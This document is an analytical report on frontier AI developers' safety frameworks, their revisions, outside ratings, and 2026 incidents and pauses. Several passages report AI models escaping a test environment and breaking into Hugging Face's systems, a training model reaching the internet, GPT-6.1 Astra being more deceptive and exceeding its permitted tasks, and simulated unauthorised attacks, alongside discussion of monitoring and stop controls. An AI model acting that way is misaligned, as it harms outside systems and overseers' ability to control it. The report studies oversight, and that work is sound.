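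This kind of borrowing could equally be learning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all set a threshold at the point where a model helps someone with a basic scientific education to make a biological weapon. Anyone who thought seriously about the problem might choose this threshold, because many more people have a basic scientific education than a doctorate in virology.

If companies copy one another mainly to look responsible, general headings should spread quickly and demanding provisions slowly, whereas if they are learning what works, the best provisions should spread too. So far the headings have spread much further. The wide gap between the median and the peer ceiling means that strong provisions exist but most companies haven't adopted them. The gap is widest in governance, even though AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have had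 for decades.

This is better evidence for isomorphism than for shared learning, but it is far from conclusive. Most of the frameworks were less than a year old when Stelling and colleagues scored them, and companies may need longer to adopt a difficult provision. They may also have considered a rival's provision and decided it wouldn't help, which would also be learning. Nobody has measured how much any of these provisions reduces risk, so outsiders can't tell which ones a company that learns well would have copied.

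The first three companies to publish average 29%, and the nine that followed average 16%. This gap fits the two-stage model, but it could also be because the first three are among the largest developers and have had longer to revise their texts. The same problem made the hospital survey hard to interpret.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's framework

A framework can describe many safeguards and still leave someone free to set them aside. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. They sorted its provisions by strength, using a scheme developed to study how objects shape what people do. In this scheme, a speed bump "requests" that a driver slow down, while a locked gate "demands" that the driver stop. In their reading, the framework requests tests for some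 risks but does not demand any.

The most concrete evidence in developers' published safety documents is about who makes the decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The same person sets the budget for this work, can reject the group's recommendations, and can make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions.

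Stelling and colleagues gave the same document 90% for its advisory group and 90% for its board committee, which can reverse a decision. These scores are compatible with the advisory group's inability to stop a release, since OpenAI has described its safety bodies in more detail than most developers. On paper, at least, OpenAI's safety advisers are as easy to overrule as the quality policy at Kolesar's health care company.

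Two other findings are less persuasive. Coggins and colleagues compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it calls for tests in only three. A company could reasonably cover many of the others, such as unfair discrimination and environmental harm, in a different policy, and OpenAI presents the framework as one part of a larger set. They also argue that the framework requires nothing, partly because it is only a PDF file. By that standard no written policy requires anything, including Aldermoor's rule that a technician must check every gauge, so this part of the argument can't be used to distinguish strong frameworks from weak ones.

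### Changes that companies do not announce

Everything so far describes frameworks at one moment. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, what a commitment covers, how firmly it binds, or what follows from a test result. He also checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

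Google DeepMind removed a figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text specified research at about twice the rate of 2020–2024, while the new text refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Companies published accounts of eight revisions. Those revisions contained 392 material changes in total. The companies left out 118 of the changes (30%) and described another 134 only vaguely, for example by mentioning that safeguards had become less prescriptive without identifying which ones. A reader could properly identify the remaining 140 (36%). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

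Among the commitments that Zhu could trace from an old version to a new one, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to 48% when new commitments are included, since Zhu's table lists 230 weakenings, 77 strengthenings and 173 additions. Whether an addition makes up for a loss depends on their content. A company that drops a promise to pause and adds two promises to publish reports has made more promises, but it is probably no safer.

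Companies also failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu connects this with Meyer and Rowan, whose theory suggests that an organisation will advertise what it adds to its formal structure and say little about what it loosens. He doesn't claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose, because the people who write these accounts may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

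Decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan described it, is a gap between policy and practice, whereas Zhu measured a gap between a policy and its announcement. In one respect, his result points away from ceremonial adoption. In the ceremonial version of Aldermoor, nobody has reason to relax the ten-day design review, because nobody follows it. A company that bothers to loosen a commitment seems to expect that the commitment would otherwise constrain it, or at least that someone would notice the breach.

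The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, did the first round and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's own framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes, so many of the changes were coded with a tool made by the company that that framework belongs to. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, the share of changes that the accounts did not clearly identify fell from 58% to 52–55%. The broad result therefore doesn't depend on one model, but all the models used were Anthropic's.

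Readers could see every change to a company's safety framework if the company published a redline, a copy with the changes marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions. Current law doesn't require them. California requires a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European code calls for a log of how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both by describing its changes in general terms.

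### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy's largest revision, took effect in February 2026 without a redline showing what had changed. Until then the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to do this unilaterally.

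Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It published this reasoning at length, and Stelling and colleagues compare the revision favourably with other companies' unexplained changes. But Zhu found that the explanation did not clearly identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

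Whether it helps for one developer to pause alone depends on how the risks combine. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers are about to build equally powerful models, and that the careful one has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the careless one a 3% chance. If only the first model to arrive is dangerous, perhaps because governments then step in, the careful developer should try to arrive first, since pausing raises the risk from 1% to 3%. If each model adds its own risk, pausing lowers the total from about 4% to 3%. Anthropic's argument holds only if the first case is closer to reality. Nobody knows which case is closer, and a company that earns money from its models has a financial interest in believing it is the first.

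Critics think the promise lasted only until keeping it might have required a sacrifice. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, said they had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with adequate safety measures. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic restore its pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes timing as the larger problem, because the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

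Anthropic may have meant the old pledge in 2023, when it had fewer competitors close behind, and changed its mind when the situation changed, so the revision doesn't show that the pledge was ceremonial. It does show that a pledge is a weak signal if the company can withdraw it with little consequence. Anthropic drew criticism for withdrawing its pledge, but five months later it still had the highest grade in the index.

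Anthropic has since published version 3.1, this time with a redline. Zhu found five material changes in it.

### Whether companies showed that they kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to examining what companies did. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

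The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time. Companies that signed early tended to score higher. Members of the Frontier Model Forum did too, and all six scored at least 60%.

Protection of model weights scored lowest, averaging 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. This result is hard to interpret because some of the eleven mostly don't build their own models, so they have few weights to guard. Others may guard theirs well but say nothing, because describing their defences would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept both points and suggest that governments should write commitments to suit particular kinds of company and ask each company to report what it did.

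A zero therefore means that a company hasn't shown it kept a promise, not that it broke one. A point is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the company supplied the information behind it. Someone who rated Aldermoor this way would read its web page about gauge calibration without inspecting any gauges. The study does show that nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises. They made those promises to the White House in public, and a year and a half later outsiders could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

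### Grades from a panel of experts

The July 2026 index is the newest edition and the broadest of these ratings. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from the harms models cause today to what the companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a questionnaire. Seven reviewers then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

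| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Besides Russell, the reviewers were the academics David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Krueger also founded the organisation Evitable. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel may grade severely, which would lower every company's marks but affect their ranking less, unless the reviewers also favour companies that talk about catastrophe the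 way they do. Mistral, whose managers often play down such risks, came last. It objects that the index penalises companies that release their weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that all seven graders agreed or that some gave an A and others an F. The difference matters because the evidence is so open to interpretation.

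The four companies that didn't answer the questionnaire (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) score 0.58 on average, against 1.83 for the five that did. Companies with little to report may be the least willing to answer. But reviewers may also give a company a lower grade when they know less about it, so some of the gap could come from missing information instead of bad practice.

The grades in the last column reflect more than the published text. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no framework, yet each has a D-, which the institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulations they operate under. For the five companies that both studies cover, the grades give almost the same order as Stelling and colleagues' scores, with only Google DeepMind and Meta switched. But both groups read many of the same public documents, so if those documents give a false picture of a company, both ratings will contain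 the same error.

### Certificates for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard for artificial intelligence, as ISO 9001 is for quality. It is the only document in this area with a certification audit. Its requirements resemble those of ISO 9001, but a company must also assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and put controls in place to address them.

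At least two of the twelve developers with frameworks have announced certificates. Amazon's cloud division announced one in November 2024 for several named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other companies. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Such certificates normally last three years, so both should still be valid if the companies have passed their annual audits.

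The scope line on the certificate matters more than the company's name. An audit of Bedrock covers how Amazon runs that service, but not how another company trained a model that Bedrock offers, or whether anyone tested whether that model would help with biological weapons.

Even a certificate that covered a developer's whole business would certify its management system, not its models. The standard sets no level of capability at which a company must stop. The company decides which risks it will accept, and the auditor checks that it has a process for deciding and follows it. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its safety framework scored 8%.

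Audits of AI developers probably share the weaknesses that Boiral found in certification audits, because the client again chooses the auditor and knows the date. An auditor can still examine dated test records and interview the staff who made them, which none of the document studies could do. How much an audit adds depends on whether the auditor asks for the records of a test that went badly or only for the written test procedure.

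## What AI developers did when safety rules were costly, and who can check

Outsiders learn the most from records of a test that went badly when acting on the result would have required the developer to give something up. In 2026, several AI developers had to decide whether to act on such a result in a release or a training run, and outsiders could follow at least part of what they did.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

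On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having reached the "High" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls and safeguards against misuse by customers for a model at that level. If the company uses the model widely in-house, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, which should catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

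OpenAI put a lot of effort into preventing misuse. Testers spent 3,526 hours looking for gaps in one of its filters, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. But OpenAI monitored in-house use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks.

OpenAI called its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI had no evidence that the model could do this, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

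The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its Safety Advisory Group had agreed the model lacked long-range autonomy (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

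The framework's text partly supports both sides. Its description of the risks of High cyber capability mentions long-range autonomy, but the adjacent list of required safeguards does not make autonomy a condition. A separate table already calls for a misalignment report on any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability in any area. If OpenAI's reading is right, the line under cybersecurity adds little to that requirement, which favours the critics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, also took High cyber capability to trigger safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, but qualified this with "probably".

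OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is more revealing than the wording. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it treated the model as if it did. It could not reliably test for long-range autonomy either, but proceeded as if the model lacked it. Yet the system card reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work. That is far less than running an attack without direction, but it might have justified the same caution OpenAI applied to cyber capability.

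Suppose Aldermoor finds that a gauge is off by 2%, and its rule requires it to recheck 500 valves. The quality manager then says the rule was only meant to cover valves for high-pressure systems, and that the firm can't reliably tell which valves those are. The manager may be telling the truth about what the rule was meant to cover, but an interpretation that first appears when the rule becomes expensive to follow deserves less trust than one the firm wrote down earlier. To OpenAI's credit, it raised the problem itself in the system card, where critics could find it.

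### An update to Gemini 3 Deep Think

A week later, on 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. In its framework, Google promises to run risk evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

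The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that for a week Google had pointed to tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

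Gallagher writes from the accusing group's side, and the claim about the underlying model is an inference. The scores may also exaggerate the change, because the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline than Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, the increase in performance was probably large enough to count as material.

Google's two answers are compatible if it tested the update but didn't publish the results. In the passage Gallagher quotes, Google promised evaluations, and a company can evaluate a model without publishing anything. Someone with access to Google's records could check this mainly from the test dates. If Google tested the updated mode before 12 February, it kept that promise. People without such records can't tell a company that tested privately from one that didn't test.

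A numerical rule leaves less room for argument, but a developer can still claim that it doesn't cover a particular model. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit. Auditors in Gujarat tended to report pollution readings just under the limit too, but a single score isn't enough to show that xAI was aiming for that result.

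### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", the highest level, if the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

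Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts thought the models had met this definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed that they had on a plain reading, but pointed out that part of the definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether the models were Critical and promised a technical report.

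On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development, as its framework required.

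OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that didn't yet meet new security requirements. By OpenAI's own figures, monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the models it covered.

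The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

Some of this looks like substantive adoption. OpenAI published an unwelcome finding about an unreleased model within a day, when few people outside the company could have known about it, and delayed work it wanted to do. The training pause is weaker evidence, because it came after a break-in that had already alarmed the public. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's own later account says it paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden the systems it trains models on.

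OpenAI also continued some Astra training under stricter controls, although its rule for Critical models is to halt. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies only once a model has reached Critical, and only until the company has specified the safeguards, which it had done by 1 September. On that reading, a company that specifies its safeguards before it announces the level never has to halt. OpenAI controls both dates, so whether the most expensive promise in its framework applies depends largely on its own timing. It is now rewriting the framework, and outsiders will have to judge whether the new text would have stopped anything the old text stopped.

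*Path to Astra* also reports a finding relevant to partial adoption: OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in. Developers have a good reason to test models without such safeguards, because safeguards can hide a model's abilities. But critics had complained in February about this difference between protection for outside users and protection in-house.

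A second pause followed in September, after a model in training reached the internet, though OpenAI had meant it to work offline. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November account.

This incident is a rare chance to check whether staff followed a written procedure. In August OpenAI had published a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. In September the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert had the highest priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

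IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This is the kind of adaptation to look for, but it shortens only the time between the instruction and the stop. If most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding what to do, a similar delay could happen again.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which press reports did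 not name. It was not the model involved in the September incident.

Of the cases so far, this is the best evidence that a test result changed an expensive decision. OpenAI called off a launch the day before its annual developer conference because of faults it had found itself. No published threshold required this. The framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but lists using deception to undermine safeguards only as an area for further research. Staff therefore seem to have applied an unpublished standard. That suggests they took the tests seriously, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would hold back the next model over the same scores.

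The decision also has a commercial explanation. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI intends to keep refining it for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. So the company lost a launch date but kept most of its investment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had endorsed a slower pace of development earlier that month, and cancelling a launch made his endorsement more credible.

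A commercial motive doesn't make the tests ceremonial. Aldermoor's production director probably saved money in the long run by dropping the foundry that sent her bad castings, but she still needed the complaint forms to identify it. Because of the commercial motive, though, the case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that pleased its customers.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

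In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next generation. According to a Brazilian report, Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), the company moved the start from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and security. Amodei describes the delay as preventive and says that Anthropic may extend it. Smaller-scale research continues.

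The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, accepts that the schedule changed in some way but objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The best evidence that the delay is real, also given in the post, is that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, alongside a warning that safety measures could reduce revenue. A company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus, so the disclosure is harder to fake than an essay.

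The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers noticed no gap. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The exemption for safety and security research weakens the 14-day rule. If an engineer uses the new model to write software that speeds up both safety tests and training, Anthropic has to decide whether that work is exempt.

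Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises a different objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If he is right, Anthropic could keep to its delay exactly and gain very little safety, which is a possible case of means-ends decoupling.

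### Cost, timing and written rules

The table applies the same four questions to each case.

| Case | What did the company give up? | Did it act before outsiders exposed a problem? | Did the act last? | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex release | Work on misuse safeguards, but nothing for the disputed safeguards | It published its reading of the rule with the model | The dispute returned in July | Disputed |
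| Deep Think update | Nothing visible | It mentioned further tests only after questions | Unclear | Tests, probably; publication, unclear |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run | After the break-in, but early in the case of Astra | Training resumed under stricter controls | Partly |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training and evaluation of its top models | It disclosed the incident itself | 11 days | Perhaps for the one run, not for the wider pause |
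| GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch | Yes | OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions | No published threshold |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks of pretraining | Anthropic calls it preventive, but it followed the summer's incidents | Until January at the earliest | No |

Developers showed the clearest restraint where no published rule required it, while the disputes in February were about written rules. This could mean that companies take safety seriously but dislike being bound in advance. It could also reflect what gets reported, since a developer that runs a required test and delays a launch by three days without announcing it attracts no attention.

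Written rules can also distort the measurements they depend on. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements because of it. But if a company must stop when its own staff report a high reading, the staff have a reason to report a low one, and the company, like a plant in Gujarat, may prefer testers who do.

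All four acts of restraint also came after the July break-in, when journalists and governments were watching closely. By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached outside systems during evaluations. Short and Toffel found that American plants were more likely to keep their promises under close observation, so developers may have been at their most careful in the second half of 2026. Their behavior in a year with less scrutiny would be better evidence of their habits.

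### A proposal for auditing AI developers

Most of these disputes depend on facts that the company could show to someone it didn't control. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute already got different results for GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release. In OpenAI's simulations of a test that tempts a model to attack nearby systems, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Mint reports that in the institute's own simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks. The simulations differed, so the results may both be accurate, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's results would have been too reassured.

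*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of AI developers. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models that only staff use, because a model can cause harm before any customer sees it.

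Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential material and takes less on trust. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

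Auditors would have much more access than in a certification audit. They could examine a model's internal workings, the training process, records of decisions and how computing power is allocated, and they could interview staff. Records of computing power would probably be enough to check whether Anthropic waits until January, because pretraining a large model uses a great many chips. Dated test results could quickly settle the Deep Think dispute.

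Brundage and colleagues want auditing to continue after the auditor leaves. They propose occasional deep reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. A finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed. This should make last-minute preparation less useful, since a company can't prepare for a review triggered by an incident the way Aldermoor prepares for a scheduled audit.

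Auditors' independence is the least settled part of the plan. Developers can now strongly influence when outsiders test confidential material, what they examine and what they publish. The proposal calls for standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It discusses the risks of having developers pay for audits, as well as other ways to fund them, and calls for urgent work on these alternatives. Payment was also part of the reform in Gujarat. The proposal recommends a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of listed American companies. This body could serve the same purpose as the backchecks in Gujarat if it repeats some of the tests instead of only reading the reports.

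Several contributors work at organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could sell such audits or already test models, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. They also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for a long period. In September Amodei argued for such evaluators by pointing to the limits of Anthropic's own safety reports. The reports run to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

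By November, Amodei wanted a law to require them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposed principles, which include testing and auditing, as well as embedded evaluators with access like an employee's.

| | ISO 9001 certification audit | Audits that Brundage and colleagues propose | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The firm | Open, with alternatives under study | Embedding doesn't settle this |
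| Who chooses | The firm | Standard terms to prevent shopping for a lenient auditor | Embedding doesn't settle this |
| Notice | The firm knows the date | Reviews after releases and incidents, and continuous monitoring | The evaluator is already there |
| Access | Sampled records and a few interviews | Models, training, computing, decisions and staff | Like an employee's |
| Duration | Usually two or three days | Continuing | Continuing |

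After the Gujarat reform, auditors still arranged their visits in advance. Embedding an auditor at an AI developer addresses this weakness, because the auditor can see whether engineers run the dangerous-capability tests when no launch is near, and can talk to an engineer whose objection a manager overruled.

Catching an unused system requires both noticing that it is unused and reporting it. In the earlier example, certification auditors noticed 40% of unused systems and reported half of those, so they caught 20%. An embedded evaluator who noticed 90% would catch 45% if they also reported only half of those, and 90% if they could report freely.

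Whether evaluators report what they see will depend on their contracts. A company that can end the contract or withhold approval to publish has much the same power over an evaluator as a plant in Gujarat had over its auditor. Evaluators who work beside the same team for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass it. A fixed term, payment from a common fund and a right to publish without approval would help limit the company's power, and rotating evaluators would help prevent that reluctance. A purely voluntary pledge guarantees none of these protections, because a developer can easily withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its old pledge to pause.

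### What auditors would check against

Even an honest auditor at OpenAI in February would have had to decide whether the framework required safeguards against misalignment. Gallagher argues that audits achieve little if developers write weak rules for themselves. For example, to comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a separate document much thinner than its main safety policy. An auditor who checked only that document would probably find nothing wrong.

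SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, but it has no mechanism for independent verification, according to Gallagher. The maximum fine per violation is a weak deterrent for a company like OpenAI, because it is about 0.00014% of the $730 billion valuation Gallagher cites. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no national requirement for safety frameworks or outside checks.

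Gallagher's preferred model is financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting standards and a government agency oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and a contributor to the auditing proposal, has defended the loose wording of SB 53, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher's model partly addresses this concern, since an independent board of engineers could revise a standard much faster than a legislature. Such a board could also have ruled on what "in conjunction with" meant before OpenAI released its model.

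Developers have begun to ask for shared rules. On 30 November OpenAI called for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the first test as whether a developer can monitor its systems' behaviour well enough. OpenAI argues that careful companies shouldn't suffer commercially for being careful. The signalling account supports this proposal, but only if someone other than the developer judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Otherwise a careless company can make the same claim while spending less.
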